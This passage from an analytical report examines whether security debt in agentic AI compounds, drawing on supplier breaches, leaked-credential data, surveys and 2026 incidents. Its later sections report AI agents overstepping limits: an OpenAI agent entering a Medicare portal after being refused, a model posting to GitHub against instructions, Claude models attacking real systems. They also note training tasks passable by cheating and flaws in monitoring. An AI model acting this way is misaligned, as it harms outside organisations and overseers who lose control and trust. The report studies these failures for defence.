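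This growth doesn't compound, however. With 10% clearance, the debt rises by 0.067 in the first period and by only about 0.02 in the twelfth. If the firm repairs nothing, the debt rises by the same 0.097 every period until it reaches the limit of 1. Equation 2 adds no interest to old debt, because the multiplier on that debt, 1 − φR, can never be more than 1. If old debt grew by 15% a period while the firm cleared 10%, the multiplier would be 1.05 and the increases would get larger each time. *Managing Technical Debt* explains compounding by the way old debt reduces the effort available for repairs, but Equation 2 doesn't include that effect either.

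In this model, then, any compounding of the debt has to come from the coupling in equation 4. That equation takes the weighted sum of the six scores and adds, for every pair, the product of the two scores and a coupling weight. Suppose tools and memory each have a weight of 0.3 and the pair has a coupling weight of 0.4. If both scores are 0.2, the total is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.016 = 0.136. If both are 0.4, it is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.064 = 0.304. Doubling both scores therefore multiplies the total by about 2.2.

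Hydari and colleagues give plausible reasons for coupling, such as that a memory with no rules does more harm when the routing of work is also unclear. But they make the coupling term optional, and suggest that a team with little data set all the term's weights to zero. The model's user therefore decides whether debts multiply, much as a user of ISACA's index does. The equation also handles only pairs, so it cannot represent a danger like the trifecta, which appears only when all three elements are present.

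The model counts the wholesaler's connections and its September decision as operating exposure rather than debt. Operating exposure covers tools, permissions and autonomy, and it raises running costs even when debt is zero. Under the assumptions in the invoice example, going from five connections to 15 raises the cost of security work by only about 22%, and security work is the most sensitive of the eight cost categories. If that were realistic, security work would grow far more slowly than the number of connections. The 22% does not measure the loss from a breach.

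Hydari and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the method and did not fit the model to incident data. They also concede that average costs may poorly represent rare but severe failures, and a stolen customer list is one such failure. The model is more useful for tracking maintenance costs than for predicting breaches.

Their companion paper, *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), describes an insurance workflow observed in practice that used separate agents for car, home and life policies, one after another. Each agent added a delay and another place where the process could fail, and a change to one could mean retesting the whole chain. If three agents each change once a quarter and every change requires a test of all three, the firm runs nine tests a quarter, and with six agents it runs 36. The work of changing agents can therefore multiply when they depend on one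 another, regardless of whether the chance of a break-in does.

### Two break-ins through connected services

Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and some had also connected it to their Google email. The law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025. They stole the OAuth tokens that Drift used to log in to other services. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

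The attackers did not need to trick the chat agent, because a token works for whoever holds it. The breach is therefore not a test of the trifecta, and it could have happened with a conventional program. It is a much better example of the risk of sharing a supplier. To each customer, connecting Drift probably looked like a small, separate decision, but they all depended on the same company to keep their tokens safe.

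Two kinds of old permission made the theft worse. The first was the tokens, which gave standing access until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on 20 August. The second was the passwords and keys in the stolen data. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers searched the data for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. If an employee had once pasted such a key into a support case, the connection to Salesforce also gave the attackers access to whatever that key opened.

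Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those other keys. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) quotes Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni, who says the keys stay valid until each customer replaces them. In January 2026 the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and extortion demands, which the news site BleepingComputer linked to data from the Drift thefts.

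The attackers' reach was also limited. In the attack on Google email, which affected very few accounts, they could open only the accounts that a customer had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same company. Here, each account the customer connected added one to the number exposed.

The closest counterpart in 2026 is the June break-in at Klue, a market intelligence service that customers connect to their sales tools. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), the attackers entered on 11 June with an unused credential from an abandoned prototype. They changed Klue's software to collect customers' tokens for Salesforce and eight other products, including Slack, Zoom and Google Drive, then used stolen tokens to take data from customers' sales systems. Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*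 (2026) reports that Klue noticed the activity on 12 June and had removed the attackers' code by the next day.

*Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity companies had confirmed by 22 June that the breach affected them. That is a minimum for one industry, so it cannot be compared directly with Google's 700. One of the five, Huntress, said it lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords. Because the stolen data contained no keys, the theft was less likely to spread as the Drift thefts did.

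The two cases only partly support the idea that risk multiplies. A customer that connected nine products to Klue exposed up to nine sets of data, so each connection added to the exposure without multiplying it. The loss grew faster only where data in one system contained credentials for another, as happened to some Drift customers. Neither case shows how likely a break-in is, because both became public only after something had gone wrong, and nobody has counted the connected services that went a year without a break-in.

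One employee's connection to an AI tool let attackers into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that the employee had connected a work account to a tool from Context.ai, although Vercel itself was not a Context customer. Attackers who had broken into Context used that connection to take over the employee's Google account, then entered some of Vercel's internal systems. They obtained credentials belonging to a limited number of Vercel's customers. They could read only the settings that nobody had marked as sensitive, a choice unrelated to the AI tool.

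## Does the risk grow when nobody adds anything?

The attackers who broke into Klue used a credential left over from an abandoned prototype. Nobody had to connect anything new for it to do harm. If security debt bears interest, a leftover like this should become more dangerous, or harder to remove, each month the organisation leaves it in place.

Suppose the kitchen equipment wholesaler stops changing its sales-report agent in October, just as the sales manager leaves, and grants it no further access. The security debt accrues interest only if an incident becomes more likely in any given month, or if the loss or the repair becomes more expensive. The evidence leans towards a slow rise in risk, mainly because leaked keys stay valid for years and connected systems keep filling with data. The rate is unmeasured, because none of the surveys and counts that people cite for it compares incidents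 among old agents with incidents among new ones.

### The owner leaves and the purpose lapses

The manager read the report every Monday and would probably have noticed something odd in it. Now that he has left, a hijacking could go on for months, so the likely loss is larger. Narrowing the agent's key also takes more work, because an administrator must now work out alone what the report needs. Both increases happen without anyone touching the agent, but they happen only once, so the risk rises in October and then stays level.

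Many agents may never have had an owner. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey of 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Only 15% said more than three-quarters of their organisation's agents had a defined owner, and 34% put the share between 26% and 50%. Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. An agent that never had an owner has this extra risk from its first day, rather than gaining it with age.

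The agent can also lose its purpose. Suppose the next sales manager prefers a dashboard and stops opening the report. On the earlier invented figures, the agent with a narrow key saves £3,900 a year of a clerk's time and carries an expected loss of £550, so the firm is £3,350 a year better off. Once nobody reads the report, the saving disappears and the £550 remains, so the firm is worse off even though the agent is no more dangerous than before. The fix may even be cheaper now, since the firm can switch the agent off instead of narrowing its access. But somebody first has to check whether the finance department's credit-limit agent still reads the report.

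The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) calls such agents retirement debt, which it says "will continue to grow" if left unchecked. The number of leftover agents surely does grow in an organisation that keeps creating agents and never removes any. If 20 agents lose their purpose each year, the organisation has 20 leftovers after one year and 60 after three. The total risk then rises in a straight line, because the number of agents grows while the risk from each stays the same.

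Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, makes a stronger claim on behalf of Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents. He writes that the risk from unretired agents "compounds over time", and that an agent which was low-risk in January "may be sitting on production database access in December". But an agent gains that access only if somebody grants it, which is an addition, or turns the database it already reads into a production one.

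### What 418 respondents reported in January 2026

The usual evidence for retirement debt is a survey that Token Security commissioned and paid for. The company wrote the questionnaire with analysts from the Cloud Security Alliance, who interpreted the results themselves. The survey received 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. The questions in the table are based on the two organisations' paraphrases, not the exact wording of the questionnaire.

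| What respondents said about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It has high visibility into AI agents and autonomous workflows | 68% |
| In the past year it discovered at least one agent or workflow that security or IT did not know about | 82% |
| It made such a discovery more than once | 41% |
| It clearly documents what its agents are for | 59% |
| It reviews agents' permissions | 68% |
| It has a formal process for retiring agents | 21% |
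| They are highly confident that it retires agents fully | 19% |
| In the past 12 months it had a security incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |

According to the press release's headline, 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". Respondents had reported something narrower, since an agent that the IT department has already discovered is no longer unknown. "Workflow" also covers more than agents in the strict sense. About half of respondents had found the unexpected agents or workflows in internal automation or scripting environments, and some of what they found may have been ordinary scripts.

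The share of respondents who claimed high visibility and the share who reported an unknown agent add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have done both. The explanation in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) is that a team can see enough to run its agents from day to day without seeing all of them. Another possible explanation is that teams that look harder find more unknown agents.

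The 65% reporting an incident needs similar care. Simko says that among the organisations affected, 61% reported exposure or mishandling of sensitive data, 43% disruption to operations and 35% financial costs. So about 40% of all respondents reported exposed or mishandled data. None of the affected organisations described an incident without material impact, which is surprising because security teams handle many incidents that cause no harm. Respondents may have counted only the events they remembered as serious. The survey appears to be the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, whose sign-up page lists the same topics. That page advertised a prize draw and about 29 questions in five minutes, which leaves about ten seconds a question, too little time to consult an incident log.

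Even perfect answers would describe only one moment, so the share with a formal retirement process could be 21% whether the number of leftover agents was rising, steady or falling. We also can't learn much from the incidents about neglect over many years, because most of the agents were probably new. In Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the company's chief executive recalled that a year earlier many organisations would have claimed to have few agents or none.

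The 65% is 18 points higher than the figure in the Zenity survey, where 47% of respondents had seen an agent incident in the past year. The gap is too large to be sampling error, but differences in the wording and in who answered are a more likely explanation than a rise in incidents. Both questions covered the previous year, so the two periods mostly overlap. For real growth to explain the gap, at least a third of the organisations without an incident by the autumn would have needed to have their first one by January.

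A proper test of whether risk grows with age would compare monthly incidents per agent between three-month-old and two-year-old agents with similar permissions. It would still understate the effect of age if firms remove agents that cause incidents early on, because the older group would then exclude those agents.

### Keys that leak and stay valid

Credentials have a better time series. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed keys and passwords, tracks a set of secrets that leaked into public code on GitHub and that it confirmed were working in 2022. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. Only about one in twelve of the secrets that worked at the start of that year had stopped working by the end.

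GitGuardian's retest found fewer working keys in this collection, which suggests that the danger from these keys has fallen. When it published the earlier figure, GitGuardian (2025) had described the working keys as an attack surface that "grows more dangerous with each passing day". The total exposed on GitHub is probably growing, since GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. But these new secrets don't make a key from 2022 more dangerous.

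A chart on the company's website seems to group the leaked secrets by the year they became public.

| Year of the leak | Still valid in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2022 | 64% |

If that reading of GitGuardian's chart is right, owners disable almost a quarter of leaked secrets fairly soon and very few afterwards. Veracode's data on old software flaws show much the same pattern.

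GitGuardian's explanation is that keys are hard to replace. Teams copy a key into build systems, several code repositories and container images, and share it with other teams and suppliers. Replacing it may break whatever depends on it, so they do nothing. The company also analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious software packages collected secrets from thousands of developers' machines. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. This makes it easy to see why people put off replacing keys, though one snapshot can't show that old keys have more copies than new ones.

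A key can become more dangerous with age even if its permissions never change, because a copy that leaks one year can still be misused in later years. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the wholesaler's database key leaks, and a 20% chance each year that somebody misuses a leaked key. (Both figures are invented, and any leak counts from the start of its year.) The chance of misuse is 1% in the first year and about 1.8% in the second, when the key could have leaked in either year. If nobody has misused the key by then, the chance reaches 2.8% in the fourth year and 4.3% in the tenth.

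This is interest in the proper sense, because the risk in any given year rises even though the firm has added nothing. The rise slows from the second year onwards, though, and the risk never exceeds 5%, the rate at which keys leak in this example. If the firm issued a new key each January and cancelled the old one, the risk would stay at 1%.

GitGuardian's retest supports the assumption that leaked keys go on working, but it provides little evidence about the other numbers. Public code on GitHub includes hobby projects, and the company concedes that a valid secret is not always a dangerous one. It also can't test many kinds of secret for validity. Few of the keys from 2022 can have belonged to agents like today's, for which GitGuardian has only a single year's count. In 2025 it found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 worked when it detected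 them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) gives a much more positive picture of how quickly organisations replace credentials. It reports 383 survey responses from August and September 2025, and the identity-security company Oasis paid for the study and helped to design it. Only 24% of respondents said their organisation takes more than 24 hours to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure, and 30% said it takes more than a day to assess a serious leak. If most organisations act within a day, it seems strange that 64% of GitGuardian's keys remained valid for years.

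The survey asked professionals about leaks their organisations knew of, whereas GitGuardian also counts leaks that the owner never noticed, many of them by individuals. GitGuardian does email people whose secrets it finds, but it sent 2.5 million alerts in 2025, far fewer than the number of new secrets. The keys that take longest to replace matter most here, and an organisation can't replace a key it has lost track of. More than 16% of the respondents said their organisations don't track the creation of AI-related identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a credential can remain valid after the agent or pilot project that used it is gone.

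The Oasis survey also covers only one point in time. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), 12% of organisations were highly confident that they could prevent attacks through non-human identities. In a Cloud Security Alliance (2024) survey with a different sponsor, Astrix Security, 15% were confident of securing such identities. The two surveys asked different questions, and even if the questions had been identical, a fall of three points could easily be due to chance.

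That earlier survey did at least cover the causes of incidents. In a chart from Astrix Security, failure to replace credentials appears in 45% of answers and identities without an owner in 32%. Both problems can develop through neglect. But excessive privileges, which an account may have had from its first day, appear in 37%.

Datadog's yearly counts suggest that old keys tend to persist. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of identities with a key more than a year old fell from 60% to 59% on Amazon's cloud, from 62% to 55% on Google's and from 46% to 40% on Microsoft's (Dark Reading, *Unmanaged Cloud Credentials Pose Risk to Half of Orgs*; Datadog, 2025). Yet Datadog finds that keys more than three years old have become more common on Amazon's and Google's clouds since 2024. The counts measure only age, so they show how many keys could have leaked unnoticed over time but not how many did.

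### Data that gathers behind an old permission

The wholesaler's key opens every customer record, including those of customers who sign up after the firm has frozen the agent. If the number of customers grows by 10% a year and the cost of a theft grows with it, a theft that would cost £200,000 now would cost £242,000 after two years and about £322,000 after five. The cost compounds, but only as fast as the number of customers grows. Deleting the records of former customers would offset some of that growth.

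An agent's reach can grow faster when it is connected to systems where people leave passwords. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the incidents it recorded inside organisations in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as the chat service Slack and the task tracker Jira. It rated 57% of these as critical, compared with 44% of the incidents found only in code. In Gevers's example of the database key pasted into a Slack channel, the connected assistant could then reach that database, though nobody had changed the assistant's permissions.

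A theft at the software company Red Hat in October 2025 shows how much sensitive information can collect in one place. According to GitGuardian, attackers copied 28,000 repositories from a server that Red Hat's consultants used. The files held customers' keys, database passwords and network details, and the theft affected about 800 organisations. No AI agent caused the theft, but an agent with permission to read such a server would have access to more of this information with each new client. None of these figures measures how quickly the contents of a typical chat channel or code server become more valuable to a thief, so the growth rate in the wholesaler's example remains a guess.

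### Updates from the supplier

Suppliers may update an agent's model or tools even if the firm using it changes nothing. A tool that gains new functions can cause authority drift, where an agent's powers change but its model and code do not. Supplier updates can also reduce the risk. GitGuardian tracked public code changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code and found 31 leaked secrets per 1,000 changes in August 2025, about 2.4 times the rate for people working without it. By December the rate had fallen to 13, about the same as theirs.

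GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. If the new model was the cause, users became safer without doing anything. But the number of changes made with Claude Code rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so most of the December users were not the people who used it in the spring, and they may have been more careful. The leak rate also covers only one kind of mistake, putting secrets into code, and an agent that does this less often could be just as easy to hijack.

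Suppliers can also expose customers who have changed nothing. Smithery runs a registry where developers find and host programs that give agents tools. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw there that exposed a token with excessive privileges. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. In an actual attack on another supplier, Klue, the attackers altered its software to collect customers' tokens. In both cases, a customer reviewing its own settings would have found nothing new.

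### Better attackers and better models

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws faster, so an old weakness may become easier to exploit even if it doesn't change. OpenAI's models showed some of this ability when they escaped their test environment in July. However, some models may have become harder to hijack, judging by the 720 failed attempts in the test that Anthropic commissioned.

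For prompt injection, the number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose outsiders send the wholesaler's agent 50 hidden instructions a year and 2% of them work, causing one hijacking a year. AI tools then make the messages so much easier to write that 500 arrive each year. The expected number of hijackings rises to ten a year if the agent still runs on the original model, but falls to one every two years if a newer model has cut the success rate to 0.1%. The effect of leaving the agent alone therefore depends partly on whether the supplier replaces the model automatically, and a firm that has fixed the version to keep its reports consistent may be worse off.

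Better models don't protect against the use of stolen credentials, such as Drift's tokens, while better tools can help attackers on both routes. A better model could plausibly reduce the overall risk from year to year for an agent with a narrow key and a mailbox open to strangers. But the sales-report agent's key opens the whole customer database, and a better model doesn't make the most expensive theft any harder.

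To calculate the balance, the wholesaler needs to know how many attempts its agent faces and how many would work. Neither Microsoft's attack figures nor the test of the Claude models can provide those numbers. The wholesaler could repeat its own mailbox test every quarter with the same hidden instructions to see whether the agent had become easier to hijack, but this wouldn't measure how often real attackers try.

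## Does autonomy grow faster than oversight?

The wholesaler froze its agent in October, but a firm that keeps granting autonomy needs its oversight to keep up. If people hand over decisions faster than anyone reviews the results, unchecked actions accumulate, which was the third condition for the risk to compound like debt. The evidence suggests that people hand over autonomy quickly and that oversight can lag by months, even at the companies that build the models. It doesn't show that the lag is growing, because none of the studies tracks both autonomy and oversight in the same organisations over time.

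### How approvals change with experience

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own customers, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Much of it concerns Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn these requests off and let the agent run. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%.

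More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step.

The company's internal results support the idea that this trust is justified. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, people can check it less without letting more mistakes through. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. An agent can also complete a task successfully while having far more access than it needs.

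The interruptions are also only limited evidence of vigilance. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these users seem to have been directing the work rather than looking for danger.

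The security newsletter Resilient Cyber compares these findings with a 93% approval rate for the agent's requests. That rate fits either reading, because a careful user would approve 93 requests in 100 if 93 were harmless, and a bored user who rejected 7% at random would have the same rate while letting through 93% of the dangerous requests. To tell the two users apart, someone would have to plant dangerous requests and count the refusals. The wholesaler could have tried this while the sales manager was still checking the agent's drafts.

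Users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have stopped using it much earlier, so part of the rise from 20% to 40% may reflect who stayed.

The study compares beginners with veterans, so it doesn't show that the average user grants more autonomy each month. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic thinks people still give its models less autonomy than the models could handle.

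Watching an agent works fairly well in programming, because developers can test code before they release it. It works badly for the wholesaler's agent, because the email has gone by the time anyone interrupts. Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and the wholesaler's September decision put its agent's emails in this group.

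People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both shares are probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval for every action. Such a rule would slow down the agents Anthropic sells, but the six cyber agencies don't ask for approval of every action either.

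### What 1,100 decision-makers told Illumio

Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers from a wider range of organisations, as Help Net Security reported in October 2026. The table paraphrases their answers.

| What respondents said about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It lets AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year ago | 70% |
| It has visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems | 84% |
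| It can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| It deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| It had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
| One of its two main controls is an explicit definition of what an agent may do | About 25% |

If everyone answered every question, at least 35% of respondents claimed visibility but could not audit every action, and between 21% and 51% had handed decisions to agents but lacked a full audit trail. In that second group, an agent can act without approval and nobody can reconstruct everything it did.

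These figures still don't show whether autonomy is growing faster than oversight, because the 70% measures a change over a year and the 49% a single point in time. If only 20% of these organisations could audit every action a year earlier, oversight would also have improved quickly. The 70% also includes both organisations that let an agent reorder printer paper and those that let one approve payments. About three in ten said they would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work, which is a better sign that some firms are delegating serious decisions.

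Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when naming their two main controls, they chose explicit limits least often, behind instructions built into the AI, containment from outside and human oversight. A firm with narrow permissions could still have left them out if it relied more on two other controls. Illumio sells software that limits what systems can reach, so it benefits if readers conclude that firms neglect such limits. The result is still worrying, because instructions built into the AI work only as long as the model follows them.

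The incident figure is higher than the 65% in Token Security's survey and the 47% in Zenity's, but a "warning sign" is a much lower bar than an incident. About a quarter of Illumio's respondents reported each of three more specific events: an agent connecting to a system without security approval, an agent accessing data it shouldn't have, and an agent starting an action nobody had approved.

### Who is responsible when an agent goes wrong

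Audit trails help only if somebody has the job of acting on them. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had dealt with risks in agents they were building for users. Sixteen raised the risk of actions that nobody could properly explain or trace, and eight raised unclear accountability for an agent's actions. One of the eight worked on a system that several teams had built separately and then combined, which made it hard to say who was responsible when an action failed.

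Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. In one case, another team's tool had introduced a vulnerability, and fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developers who depended on the tool had to find workarounds. *Managing Technical Debt* warned of shortcuts like this, which leave other people to deal with the problems they cause.

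Nine developers said time pressure had led them to put off safety work. Twenty-two said controls added to engineering costs, which continue after release because somebody has to maintain the controls as new attacks appear. The interviews show ordinary deadlines creating the backlog that proponents of the debt view describe, but they don't show how large it becomes.

They also contain evidence that autonomy sometimes shrinks. Fifteen developers had made their agents more predictable by fixing some of the actions, responses or formats in advance, and one agent had become a "predefined workflow". Seven had added steps at which a person confirms or revises the agent's plans. Developers disliked that an agent with fewer tools and less freedom is less valuable to its users.

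The counts show how many people brought up a subject, so the 27 who didn't mention unclear accountability may or may not have had the same problem. IBM had an AI ethics board and software for governing AI, and Lee and colleagues recruited people with experience of reducing risks, so firms without such resources may well do worse.

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio thinks the business leader who approved the agent's use should answer for what it does, and the security chief should be responsible for its limits and for how quickly someone can stop it. He tells Help Net Security that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production. This rule would at least make the person who benefits from a bad decision bear its consequences.

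### OpenAI's long-running model

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, say that agents' autonomy rose during 2025 while governance for them has only begun to emerge. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, at least part of the problem is how organisations apply those methods. AI developers, who use agents heavily themselves, published unusually detailed accounts in 2026 of what went wrong.

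OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI released it only for limited, monitored use inside the company, in an environment with restricted outside access. Even so, the model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one internal evaluation, it was instructed to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub. The model published its results on GitHub, despite restrictions that should have prevented it.

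The model gave text it had read priority over what its user wanted, as in prompt injection but without an attacker. The wholesaler's agent could make the same mistake with an innocent line in a customer's email, such as "please copy our accountant into all replies".

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones low in severity. It had restored limited access several weeks before the July announcement. The company doesn't say when it paused the model or how long the failures took to discover.

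The main cause was the model's behaviour, though weaknesses in the restrictions made it possible. Of the cases from AI developers, oversight kept up best in this one, because OpenAI started with limited use, monitored it and withdrew access when problems appeared. The favourable assessment of the new safeguards is OpenAI's own. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this.

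### Twelve weeks until Australia knew

OpenAI was much slower to notice what another agent did in June. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines when a request for data was refused. Without permission, it then entered an old portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and copied files that weren't public. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics, and the government said it had no evidence that the agent had seen personal information.

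Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled in November, dates the access to 19 June. OpenAI found it 53 days later, on 11 August, during a review of what its models had done in training. After another 30 days, it told the Australian government by emailing a general address for reporting flaws, which staff check once a day. Officials noticed the message on 11 September, 12 weeks after the access.

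The agent's speed or skill can't explain the last 30 days, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. OpenAI may have spent some of that time investigating. In October the company conceded to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. It told the inquiry that this let it notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access, far sooner than 30 days. But the alarm didn't keep the agent out, so the improvement was in detection and disclosure.

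The intrusion looks like model behaviour, since the agent carried on after a refusal. A single error is an unlikely explanation, because by September at least four Australian government sites had been affected, including the Medicare portal. The long delay came from a gap in oversight, because OpenAI had let models in training reach the internet without an adequate alarm. Government neglect may also have contributed, although an old portal isn't necessarily neglected.

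### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began the search and stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second such disclosure by a major AI company in a month.

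In the tests, a model has to break into an invented company's network and retrieve hidden text. To measure everything the models could do, Anthropic ran the tests without the usual safeguards, on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. It told the models they had no internet connection, but they did have one because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

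In August Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | 11 August | 53 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | About three months |
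| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | About seven months |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It partly withdrew that description in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. The company now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. The case that worries it most involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of that test with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

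The other models behaved differently. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried and failed to attack a real software project. This supports the revised explanation, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain the attempt. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in the institute's later investigation, the model often continued even when told that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic reran the test from one point,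 Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. A firm that changes its agent's model may therefore need to test the agent again, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

The open connection in Anthropic's tests began as a configuration error. But affected runs date from January to July, and in that time nobody established that the test environments were closed. An unknown weakness that stays in place is security debt on the broad definition, and each new run could have caused harm through it. The models' bad behaviour once they were online also contributed to the incidents.

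### Anthropic's backlog in the spring

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic says it decided in early April that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Its newest model was worth stealing, it kept adding infrastructure, and its employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that its access controls and monitoring weren't built for. This is one company's judgement, without published measurements, but it is unusually direct for a company that sells agents.

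The organisation moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. They reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to the files that make up the models. They also retired old infrastructure and blocked outgoing traffic from the organisation's computing clusters by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

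This work overlooked the tests, especially those in outside firms' environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. The first three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs. A review of a random 10% of the runs (an illustrative share) would have about a 47% chance of including at least one of those six, and could still miss the incident. The office of US Representative Casar argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The search did start only after OpenAI's disclosure.

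A second backlog built up in the practice tasks Anthropic uses to train its models. By the spring the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide on each task that the automated checks flagged, and faulty tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating, began to outpace repairs. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and returned them to use only after someone had fixed them.

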